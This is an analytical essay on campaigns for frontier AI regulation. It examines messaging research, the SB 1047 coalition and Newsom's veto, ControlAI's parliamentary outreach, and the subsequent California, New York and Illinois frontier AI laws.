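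Trippenbach and colleagues support this by arguing that most of the public sees AI as part of a wider set of pressures that make life less secure, not as a separate problem. In the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey, women and people on lower incomes were more worried about AI than average. Across all respondents, 42% thought developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. On this view, campaigners can draw on an existing sense of grievance and don't have to create concern about AI from nothing.

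The theory does not fit well with the paper's advice about whom to recruit, because the two groups it recommends are not the most disadvantaged. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" tend to be highly educated office workers who use AI a lot and fear for their jobs, while "World Guardians" are generally better off and think their own jobs are fairly safe. Both groups vote and take part in civic life more than most people. The people most likely to act may therefore not be those with the strongest grievances, and may want different laws from them. Someone who sees AI as part of an unfair economy could reasonably put higher taxes on technology companies ahead of independent tests of their models.

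Internet searches give the strategy some support. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the extinction warnings of 2023 and the British AI Safety Summit. They rose in August 2025, when news outlets reported that Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Searches for "AI extinction" also rose a little. A story about an everyday product may have led some people to think about AI law, and a few to think about extinction. But the people searching for AI regulation may have wanted rules on chatbots for teenagers, and search data can't show whether their interest lasted.

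The next step is turning public anger into a suitable law. The paper lists measures that politicians might adopt after a suicide linked to a chatbot and that could also reduce catastrophic risk: safety testing before release, independent audits, liability for harm, transparency and whistleblower protection. SB 1047 contained versions of most of these.

Whether such measures would help depends on which systems they cover and what companies must test for. A law on companion chatbots could require a small start-up to check how its product responds to a suicidal teenager, yet not cover a much more capable model that a large developer uses only internally. Testing for dangerous advice to teenagers also requires different expertise from testing for help with biological weapons. A regulator could take on both tasks if it had the power to inspect any model before release, but not if it only checked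 users' ages.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the strategy could stall after winning age limits or parental controls that calm the public without addressing larger risks. These separate concessions would then crowd out broader regulation. They think campaigners can prevent this by presenting each scandal as evidence of a wider failure to govern AI, but the message test did not measure whether people accept that connection.

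*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites the Online Safety Act as a precedent for a narrow scandal producing a broad law. After the British teenager Molly Russell died, her father campaigned against the harmful material that Instagram's algorithm had sent her. The Act that followed covered much more than one platform or one kind of content, and ministers have kept extending it. However, it still deals with what people encounter online, the kind of harm that started the campaign. Frontier AI regulation would have to address a different kind of harm, and the essay calls the overlap between the two its least proven claim.

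### Turnout

The essay also compares protests over AI extinction risk with opposition to data centres. PauseAI's largest protest, held in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. In the same period, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a proposed data centre in one Pennsylvania town. Elsewhere in the United States, organisers of public meetings about data centres had to move them outdoors to fit everyone in.

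The 1,800 signatures and 300 marchers are not comparable measures of commitment, because signing a petition takes a minute and a march can take a day. Attendance at the crowded meetings would be a better comparison with the march, but the essay gives no figures. The difference in local interest is probably still real, because London has millions of residents and the Pennsylvania petition came from a small town.

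The London figure may even overstate how many people protested because of extinction risk. The Contentious Politics of AI Network reports that Pull the Plug, a group that wants citizens' assemblies to help govern AI, planned a London demonstration for 28 February. It also describes a protest in the city around that time as the largest ever against AI. If this was the same event as PauseAI's, some of the 300 people may have come for other reasons.

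The gap may depend more on the decision at stake than on the harm. Residents at a data centre meeting can put pressure on a council that is about to vote, and if they win, the data centre isn't built. A march against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, has no comparable vote to influence. Catastrophic risk has drawn large crowds when there was a specific decision to oppose. In the Netherlands, for example, a demonstration against cruise missiles drew a far larger share of the population than any AI protest has. *Effective AI Outreach* argues that mass movements turned the abstract danger of nuclear war into a public cause and helped bring about arms treaties.

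Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war was less abstract because many people in the 1980s remembered bombed cities. The distinction is fair, but it suggests that a serious AI disaster could change how people respond to warnings about extinction.

### The case for stating the risk directly

Some campaigners reject the strategy of starting with everyday harms. They think that campaigners who believe AI could kill everyone should say so, and they argue that a campaign about jobs or chatbots will produce laws about jobs or chatbots. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, has tested this direct approach on British politicians.

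ControlAI began briefing parliamentarians in September 2024 and asking them to support a public statement, according to its *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. The statement acknowledged the concern that AI poses an extinction risk and called for targeted regulation of the most advanced systems. *What we learned from briefing 70 lawmakers on the threat* reports that people had warned ControlAI that such strong wording would never win support. One in three of the lawmakers it met signed anyway. Because the statement specifies the most advanced systems, signing it shows clear support for frontier rules, which signing a general call for "AI regulation" would not.

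By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings. The hack of Hugging Face came later, in July, so it cannot explain the signatures.

ControlAI's success is consistent with the message tests because the audiences were different. In the tests, members of the public read short texts. A lawmaker in a private meeting has time to ask questions, and studying unfamiliar risks is part of the job. Signing a statement is also less politically risky than voting for a law the government opposes.

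ControlAI has had some success with the public too, but that support has had little effect on Parliament. About 50,000 of the more than 200,000 people on its mailing list live in Britain. They have sent more than 10,000 emails to lawmakers and journalists, but *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* estimates that these brought in only five to ten of the parliamentary supporters. Private briefings achieved far more, which is evidence against the claim that mass pressure must come first, at least for winning over individual politicians.

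Other evidence suggests that a fuller explanation can also persuade ordinary people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk and discussion. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe if AI development continued unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew least about the subject changed their opinions most. But the audience had chosen to attend and already considered the risk very high, and the survey measured beliefs rather than action.

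How campaigners tell the story may also matter. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study in which the most compelling story was about one identifiable victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. It was the only invented story tested, and the others were real ones from the news. Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its style, but a campaign about catastrophe could still focus on a single person.

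By September 2026 the direct approach had produced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In the same month, Parliament invited Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, to give evidence after he warned publicly that AI could kill people (Koopman, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning*).

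## The coalition behind SB 1047 and the veto

In September 2024, actors, parents and feminists asked Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, a bill to regulate frontier AI that would have done little about their everyday grievances with technology, such as deepfakes, layoffs and social media. But most of the best-known groups spoke up only after the legislature had passed the bill, and Newsom then vetoed it.

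### Who joined, and when

Three organisations sponsored the bill, which in California means they promoted it alongside its author. They were the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which wanted to curb the market power of large technology companies. The earliest list of supporters, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* from April 2024, has 41 names. Most are AI safety groups, start-ups and investors. The only union is a district council of the Iron Workers.

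By 18 June, the Latino Community Foundation and SEIU California, part of a service workers' union with nearly two million members, had joined the coalition. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists both, but does not list the performers', women's and parents' groups that later became prominent.

| Supporter | Had joined by | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
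| Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | April | Catastrophic risk |
| Economic Security California Action | April | Market power of a few companies |
| SEIU California | 18 June | None quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis |
| Four professors, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton | 7 August | Catastrophic risk, falling public confidence in AI |
| SAG-AFTRA, a performers' union | 10 September | Catastrophic risk, deepfakes and stolen likenesses |
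| National Organization for Women (NOW) | 11 September | Catastrophic risk and its effect on women, company power |
| ParentsTogether Action | 17 September | Large-scale risks, company power, experience of social media |
| More than 125 people in entertainment | 24 September | Catastrophic risk, company power |

The Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1, before the Assembly committee's hearing in June. The Assembly passed an amended version 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the changes 30 to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. SAG-AFTRA, NOW and ParentsTogether Action wrote to Newsom after these votes, while the bill awaited his decision.

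In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the three sponsors also list the food and retail workers' union UFCW and the California Federation of Labor Unions as supporters but do not say when either joined.

### What the outside groups wanted

SAG-AFTRA, which has 160,000 members, cited both catastrophic risk and harm to its own members in its letter supporting SB 1047. According to The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024), the union wrote that the bill would require developers to test for disasters such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It added that it knew the dangers of AI "all too well" because its members had been victims of deepfake pornography and had their likenesses stolen.

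NOW's president, Christian Nunes, cited experts' warnings and argued that the dangers would fall disproportionately on women and other vulnerable groups. NOW had earlier supported bans on sexual deepfakes. Nunes told The Verge that she saw SB 1047 as part of a broader effort to hold large technology companies accountable, so NOW had all three motives.

Ailen Arreaza, the director of ParentsTogether Action (2024), wrote that parents were always "playing catch up" with threats such as social media and gun violence. She did not complain about chatbots or deepfakes. She argued that a handful of companies were now building AI that experts thought could endanger society, and that Newsom had a rare chance to act early. Fund Her, a group that helps elect progressive women, also based its argument on the harm social media had done to children.

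These groups' damaging experience was with an older technology. Meta and Google, which run social media or video platforms, also build frontier AI. Distrust of technology companies that began years before ChatGPT may therefore have contributed more to support for SB 1047 than dislike of AI itself.

In a letter dated 19 September, the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA, 2024) and other organisations asked Newsom to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish information about their training data. Voice actors have an interest in knowing whose recordings a company has used. Newsom signed AB 2013 and vetoed SB 1047.

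The professors made a different argument from public distrust. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) wrote mostly about weapons, attacks on infrastructure and autonomous AI, but they also argued that the public was losing confidence in AI and that basic safety checks would restore the confidence AI companies need. By this argument, a legislator could back the bill to reduce public distrust.

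SEIU's motives are less clear. The Assembly committee's summary of the arguments for the bill quoted two of the sponsors and a coalition of laboratories and start-ups, but no union. SEIU may have feared for its members' jobs, hoped to limit the power of technology companies, or agreed with the sponsors about the risk of catastrophe.

Ordinary supporters' reasons are harder still to recover, because the campaign wrote scripts for them. *Join the SB 1047 coalition*, a page on the campaign's website, gave callers a script about testing the biggest models and not trusting the industry to regulate itself. *Help spread the word!* offered influencers talking points and draft scripts. Someone who was angry about losing work to AI but read out the script would have sounded like a supporter of safety testing with no personal grievance.

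The sponsors say more than 4,000 people called the governor's office in September. California has about 30 million adults, so even if every caller lived there, they made up roughly one adult in 7,500.

### The Hollywood letter

On 17 September Newsom went to SAG-AFTRA's headquarters to sign two bills the union had championed. According to SAG-AFTRA, AB 2602 requires a performer's informed consent before anyone uses a digital replica of them, and AB 1836 protects the voices and likenesses of dead performers. A week later more than 125 actors, directors, writers and musicians published a letter asking him to sign SB 1047 as well. They thanked him for the replica laws and said this bill was "about protecting everyone" (Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024)).

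SAG-AFTRA's president, its chief negotiator and 12 members of its national board signed the letter a week after winning the replica laws, according to The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*. The timing suggests that performers wanted SB 1047 for more than protecting their likenesses, since the replica laws should have removed much of their interest in it if that had been their only reason. The union was following 18 other AI bills, mostly about entertainment, and had never before campaigned for one that did not directly concern its industry.

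This test is imperfect. The replica laws left other grievances in place, since a studio can still replace an actor with an invented character that copies nobody. SAG-AFTRA had also announced its support for SB 1047 a week before Newsom signed the replica bills, so going silent afterward would have been awkward. The letter shows only who stayed in the campaign, not how many of the union's members lost interest once they had their own protections.

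The signatories wrote about "grave threats" and cited a warning from AI company employees about biological weapons and cyberattacks. They also criticised the bill's "billionaire opponents" and asked Newsom to stand up for more than "a few Silicon Valley giants". The letter mixes concerns about catastrophic risk and company power so closely that readers can't tell from the text which one persuaded a given actor to sign.

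The comedian Adam Conover, a critic of AI, made a video supporting SB 1047 in which he dismissed much of the talk about a robot uprising as marketing. He backed the bill because he distrusted the AI companies and thought the billionaires who run them were causing real risks that they were doing too little about.

Jason George, an actor who helped negotiate the end of the 2023 actors' strike, told The Verge that performers were "the canaries in the coal mine". AI had been perhaps the biggest obstacle to settling the strike, and George said performers were so vocal because the experience had shown them how much AI would change everything. This is close to a first-hand account of spillover, but George was explaining his colleagues' views to a reporter in the middle of a campaign, and people are often poor judges of why they hold an opinion.

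### The opposition

Google, Meta and OpenAI wrote letters against the bill. The start-up investor Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned to defeat it. They and other opponents warned that AI companies would leave California, that the United States would lose its lead to China, and that developers of open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, would suffer badly.

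The industry was not unanimous. Anthropic, which the bill would probably have covered, decided that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its drawbacks after Wiener amended it in response to the company's complaints. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) counts Anthropic and Elon Musk as cautious supporters.

Trade associations objected mainly to what the bill regulated. In April a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the Senate committee that small models could be much riskier than large ones, and that the bill was therefore both too broad and too narrow. In June it complained to the Assembly that the bill regulated AI technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". The technology trade association CCIA (2024) and other business groups also objected on 23 August to "regulating the technology itself". NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter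 to Newsom* (2024) warned against copying Europe, and claimed that some of the bill's requirements went further than the EU's AI Act.

The argument about high-risk applications makes everyday harms a reason to reject a frontier bill. Someone worried about software that screens job applicants or sets bail can agree that the law should address those uses and conclude that a bill based on model size has the wrong target.

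Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called the dangers "speculative fiction" and argued that the bill would entrench the largest AI companies. Economic Security California Action took the opposite view, pointing out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled the computing power and large models that smaller firms needed, and that SB 1047 would make such companies publish fair prices. The pricing rules, which were still in the bill in June, gave people who distrusted large companies a direct benefit apart from any reduction in catastrophic risk.

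Several prominent Democrats opposed the bill even though a Democrat wrote it. Nancy Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Representatives Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren urged a veto, and The Verge counted eight California Democrats in Congress among the opponents. They argued that the bill could stifle innovation and that Congress was already working on AI. House Science Committee Democrats told the speaker of the Assembly that their committee had held 15 hearings since 2019 in which AI risks were a major focus. Supporters replied that Congress was usually slow to regulate technology. The lack of a statute after those 15 hearings somewhat supports their point.

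Academics were divided too. CalChamber (2024) reported that AI researchers from Stanford, the University of Southern California and seven University of California campuses had written against the bill in August, the same month that Bengio and Hinton wrote a letter supporting it. Two digital rights groups with long experience of the harms of ordinary technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, told the Assembly committee that they would support the bill only if Wiener amended it.

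### What Newsom objected to

In his veto message, Newsom accepted much of the case for frontier AI regulation. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and disagreed with people who thought the state had no role. But he rejected the way the bill chose which AI to regulate.

Newsom thought covering only the largest and most expensive models would give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. He wrote that it would impose strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on an empirical study of where AI was heading.

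SB 1047 would have covered a very large model that people use to draft emails, but not a small program that decides which hospital patients a doctor sees first. If danger depends on what a system is used for, the bill would have regulated the less dangerous of the two.

Supporters of frontier regulation think the danger also depends on what a model can do. Someone who wants to make a weapon can ask the same model that drafts emails for help, and anyone who steals the model can use it for anything. The developer therefore has to test the model before releasing it, when nobody yet knows all its uses. A law about hospital software protects patients but doesn't address the use of a model to make weapons. California could have had both kinds of law. Another 2024 bill, AB 2930, would have required impact assessments for automated tools that make consequential decisions, but it did not become law.

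Newsom evidently did not consider his objection about deployment decisive, because a year after the veto he signed SB 53, which also singles out developers by the computing power they use in training. If the objection were decisive, it would rule out nearly all frontier AI regulation.

Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Those criticisms can both hold, since a person can want lighter rules that cover more models. Wiener's more persuasive complaint was that the governor's office had not raised these criticisms during the legislative process, when Wiener could still have changed the bill.

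### Did the other AI laws make the veto cheaper?

Several of the 17 (by some counts 18) other AI bills that Newsom signed shortly before the veto met demands from groups that supported SB 1047. Performers got the replica laws, voice actors got AB 2013, and women's groups that had campaigned against sexual deepfakes got a new criminal offence. These may have been separate concessions that made it politically easier for Newsom to refuse SB 1047.

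Before Newsom made his decision, a person in touch with the celebrity supporters told The Verge that some people in Hollywood felt "Newsom has played them". They thought he had signed the replica bills with great fanfare so that people would believe he had dealt with AI, and would then veto SB 1047, which they called the "big one". The same person said that others still trusted him to sign it.

Newsom used other AI laws to defend the veto, which would have been harder to explain without them. Near the start of his veto message he praised the legislature's bills on deepfakes, misinformation, privacy and disruption to jobs, and later he mentioned signing "over a dozen" bills on "specific, known risks".

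The other laws could have made a veto less politically damaging without changing Newsom's decision, though. Suppose, for illustration, that he would have lost 10 units of goodwill by vetoing SB 1047 and 15 by signing it. He would have vetoed it. If the other laws reduced the loss from a veto from 10 to 6, he would still have vetoed it. They would have caused the veto only if they had reduced that loss from more than 15 units to less than 15.

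The timing of the signings is weak evidence that Newsom planned them around SB 1047. He had until 30 September to act on that bill and the others lawmakers had sent him at the end of the session, so he would have signed a batch of AI bills that month whatever he intended for SB 1047. SAG-AFTRA had pushed hard for the digital replica laws for its own reasons, and they built on terms that actors had won in the 2023 strike. On the day he signed them, a Verge article, *California governor Newsom signs AI digital replica bills*, suggested that this might be a good sign for SB 1047.

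The people who received the concessions were also not satisfied enough to stop campaigning. That counts against the idea that Newsom used the concessions to placate them, but he may have expected them to forgive him. Many of the Hollywood signatories were loyal Democrats who had supported him against the 2021 recall attempt, and they were unlikely to turn to his opponents over one AI bill.

Industry pressure explains the veto at least as well. At a conference in mid-September, Newsom worried aloud that the bill might have a "chilling effect", particularly on open-source developers. He said of AI, "This is a space where we dominate and I want to maintain our dominance". In the veto message, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. In August, he had arranged a deal with Google that ended attempts to fund local journalism by taxing technology platforms.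 According to The Verge, SB 1047 had provoked more industry opposition than any other AI bill on his desk.

Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is hard to interpret because the bill was about catastrophe and was also the one that technology companies fought hardest. It would be easier to tell which feature mattered if he had vetoed a bill on everyday harms that the industry opposed just as strongly, or signed a frontier bill that it did not mind. SB 53, which he signed, is a little like the second case because its duties are lighter.

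Newsom's objections to the bill's design may have been sincere, but they cannot be wholly separated from the lobbying against it. His points about small models and high-risk uses closely match arguments the Chamber of Commerce's coalition had been making since April. He may have learned them from lobbyists, reached them himself, or heard them from researchers such as Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who opposed the bill. He named Li as an adviser on AI when he announced the veto. Shortly before deciding, Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that with bills like this one it "depends on who the last person on the call was".

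The other laws probably made the veto easier to defend, but the cost to the industry is the more likely reason for it. Everyday harms may still have crowded out catastrophic risk in a looser sense. At the September conference, Newsom contrasted demonstrable risks with hypothetical ones and said, "I can't solve for everything". If he meant that, the two kinds of risk were competing for his attention, whether or not he saw the other laws as concessions.

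### Did grievances help the bill through the legislature?

The performers, women's groups and parents can't have had much influence on the bill's passage, because their letters came too late. The grievances that might have helped the bill in the legislature were those of unions such as SEIU and the Iron Workers, and of the Latino Community Foundation.

The votes provide no evidence that a broader coalition won over more legislators. Senate opposition grew from one vote in the spring to nine in August, even though SEIU and the foundation had joined between the April and June lists. Companies and members of Congress lobbied hard against the bill over the summer, so the new allies may have prevented worse losses. In the Assembly, SB 1047 received 48 votes and needed 41, so it would have failed if eight of those members had withheld their votes. A large union could plausibly have secured eight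 Democratic votes, but nothing in the committee analyses shows that one did.

The Assembly committee's reasons for backing the bill were mostly about catastrophe. Its analysis opens with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies listed inequality, manipulation and misinformation as dangers alongside loss of control and extinction. But the committee then described the bill as a strong framework for dealing with "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems", and called risk assessment the "bare minimum" that Californians should expect of an industry that claims to have their interests at heart. The analysis clearly shows distrust of the companies, but jobs and deepfakes play almost no part in its case for the bill.

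A group on a list of supporters may have lobbied for months or sent a single email. Better evidence would include testimony from union members at the hearings, records of which legislators SEIU's lobbyists met, and accounts from legislators who changed their votes.

The campaign shows that people with everyday grievances will sometimes back a frontier bill, even after winning protections of their own. One bill cannot show how often this happens, or whether such allies will make frontier regulation a priority. California's unions have since put much of their effort into workplace issues. In February 2026, Lassen News' *Union leaders have a message for Newsom* described the California Labor Federation's support for bills on workplace surveillance and on advance notice when AI replaces jobs. CBS News' *California labor unions urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI workplace protections* reports that union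 leaders gathered in San Francisco that September to ask Governor Newsom to sign nine bills on AI in the workplace.

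## State laws passed in 2025 and 2026

Three states enacted frontier AI laws within two years of Newsom's veto of SB 1047: California in September 2025, New York that December and Illinois in July 2026. Unions and children's groups supported the California law, and parents angry about chatbots and social media campaigned for New York's. But the governors of those two states accepted only laws that left out the strictest proposed duties, and the lighter duties probably did more than the anger to get the laws enacted.

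Legislators were not the main obstacle. The table includes SB 243, a California law on companion chatbots from the same session as SB 53.

| Bill | Lower house | Senate | Governor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | 48–16 | 30–9 | Vetoed |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | 45–7 | 29–8 | Signed |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | 119–22 | 58–1 | Signed on condition of a rewrite |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | 110–0 | 52–5 | Signed |
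| SB 243, California, 2025 | 59–1 | 33–3 | Signed |

SB 53 received fewer votes against than SB 1047, but also slightly fewer in favour. The Assembly count comes from the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), which gives no roll call. An encyclopedia article, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, attributes the 29–8 vote to the Assembly, but that vote came a day after the Assembly's and was probably the Senate's final approval. If so, California's legislature was about as willing to pass a frontier bill in 2024 as in 2025, and the difference to explain is Newsom's decision to sign the second one.

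### SB 53 and the governor's experts

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and none may punish safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

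Scott Wiener wrote the bill, and two of SB 1047's three sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, sponsored it with the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group. In the spring it contained only whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* reports no timely opposition. The Senate voted 37–0 for the bill in May, before it contained frontier safety rules. Wiener added those in July, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, after a group of experts convened by Newsom had published its final report.

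Newsom had set up the group after vetoing SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li, one of its three leaders, had opposed that bill. The group's report recommended a "trust but verify" approach in which companies disclose how they manage risk, report serious incidents and let employees raise concerns. It compared AI developers to tobacco companies, which had concealed their knowledge that smoking causes cancer. In their letter for SB 53, the sponsors matched the bill to the report almost clause by clause.

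The report probably did more to make the bill acceptable to Newsom than to determine its text. His veto message had asked for rules based on evidence, and his own experts had since supplied evidence. They had stressed independent evaluation, but lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The experts had also warned against thresholds based on a company's size, but lawmakers kept a revenue threshold and raised it from $100 million to $500 million.

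The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) called the bill "very light-touch". The bill left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Its maximum penalty was $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier draft. SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to $100 million for a $1 billion model, but only after harm or an imminent threat, whereas SB 53 allows a developer to be fined for failing to publish a document.

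Anthropic supported the bill, writing that it would legally require practices that many developers already followed, without the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations welcomed Wiener's changes but opposed the bill unless he amended it further. Chamber of Progress opposed it outright.

Groups with everyday grievances about AI also joined the coalition, and earlier than they had in 2024. The Assembly committee's list of supporters, compiled before the final votes, includes SEIU California, the state labour federation, ParentsTogether Action, Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction. It does not include SAG-AFTRA or the National Organization for Women, which were prominent backers of SB 1047. The committee chose Anthropic's letter to represent the case for the bill. The committee's background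 section mentions deepfakes, lost jobs and people's attachment to chatbots, but the bill's duties cover none of these.

### The chatbot bills of the same session

SB 243, by State Senator Steve Padilla, followed publicity about teenagers who had died or harmed themselves after conversations with companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. The best-known case was Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida. His mother, Megan Garcia, testified for the bill at several hearings, according to Padilla's office.

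SB 243 requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a protocol to prevent the chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours that they are talking to a machine. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

The campaigns for SB 243 and SB 53 overlapped. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 243* (2025) lists eight supporters in July, four of which also backed SB 53: Common Sense Media, Tech Oversight California, the Transparency Coalition and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy. A photograph published by StateScoop shows the Transparency Coalition's chief executive, Rob Eleveld, with Garcia at a press conference for SB 243 that month. But Padilla's SB 243 had no outside sponsor.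 The groups that backed both bills wanted to restrain technology companies generally, and Garcia's testimony concerned chatbots.

Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, also backed a stricter chatbot bill, AB 1064, according to Common Sense Media's *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064*. The bill would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm.

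SB 53 and SB 243 do not seem to have slowed each other. Both passed in the same week of September, and Newsom signed them two weeks apart. Amendments removed independent audits from SB 243 on 4 September and from SB 53 on 5 September. The same three business groups (the Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet) had objected to both bills, so their opposition is a more likely explanation for the removals than a trade between the two bills.

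The removal of audits from SB 243 helped split its supporters. Tech Oversight California withdrew its support, citing the loss of audits, new exemptions and weaker protections for children (Haworth 2025, *SB 243*). Common Sense Media also withdrew. Yet its head of AI, Bruce Reed, called SB 53 "a triumph for transparency and trust" after that bill had lost its audits too (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*). Common Sense Media had a stronger chatbot bill to support instead of SB 243, but no stronger frontier bill was available.

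The competition between the two chatbot bills was much clearer. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that several industry groups first opposed both, then came to favour SB 243 as an alternative to AB 1064 after Padilla made concessions. Newsom's office took part in the amendments. In October, Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064 (Common Sense Media, *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation*, 2025).

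The veto of AB 1064 helps to explain the 2024 veto, because the industry also fought AB 1064, even though it concerned children and everyday products rather than catastrophe. One coalition of start-ups and investors ran more than two dozen advertisements against it, and the bill's author said she had never seen an opponent hire new lobbyists so late to fight her. Newsom may have agreed with the industry that the bill was too broad, but on both child safety and catastrophic risk he vetoed the stricter bill and signed a lighter one. Since parents' anger over their children's deaths was not enough to get AB 1064 signed, it is unlikely to be the reason he signed SB 53.

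### New York's RAISE Act

New York is the best example of everyday grievances leading people to support a frontier law. On 12 December 2025, The Tech Oversight Project (2025) and ParentsTogether sent Governor Kathy Hochul a letter from more than 150 parents, some of whom had lost children to harms from chatbots and social media. The parents asked her to sign the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores. They argued that technology companies had released social media without safeguards, concealed the damage and fought regulation, and would do the same with advanced AI.

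This is spillover from one technology to another, at least in the letter's argument. Campaigners organised the letter, so the parents' signatures show that they accepted the argument, but not that they would have made it themselves.

The letter also described the bill as broader than it was, to fit their concerns. It listed a model that encourages minors to harm themselves, alongside one that helps produce biological weapons, as a "catastrophic failure mode" that a company would have to fix before release. But according to BillTrack50, the bill's definition of critical harm started at 100 people killed or seriously injured, so a single chatbot-related suicide would have fallen far below the threshold.

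A week later, Hochul agreed to sign a weaker version than the parents wanted. She had opened negotiations by proposing a near-copy of SB 53, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The agreed version dropped the ban on releasing unsafe models, which the letter had singled out as crucial. It also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

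New York lawmakers won some improvements on California's law. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, even if they only reasonably believe one has occurred, and must describe their safety measures "in detail". A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers, will enforce the law and can write rules. Hochul signed the final amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

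After the signing, The Tech Oversight Project (2025) credited parents with helping to push the bill "over the finish line". It had organised their letter, so it had an interest in crediting them. The parents may have made a veto more embarrassing, but California and industry had more influence on the terms of the deal. NetChoice, a technology trade association, had urged a veto partly because the bill would add to a patchwork of state laws (NetChoice's *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act*). The deal answered that objection by copying most of California's SB 53, and Tech:NYC (2025), a local industry group, welcomed the alignment on the day Hochul signed.

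Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The sponsors combined expert warnings with distrust of companies. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), they cited warnings about hacking, biological attacks and loss of control from the International AI Safety Report, written by experts from 30 countries. Bores added that technology should serve people, "not corporate power and profits".

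### Illinois adds audits

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety practices, report critical incidents within 72 hours and protect whistleblowers. From 2028, those with more than $500 million in revenue must also hire an independent auditor every year, a duty that California had dropped. Neither California nor New York law has an equivalent, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The auditor checks whether a company complies with its obligations and keeps its own safety commitments, so a company with a weak plan could presumably pass by following it.

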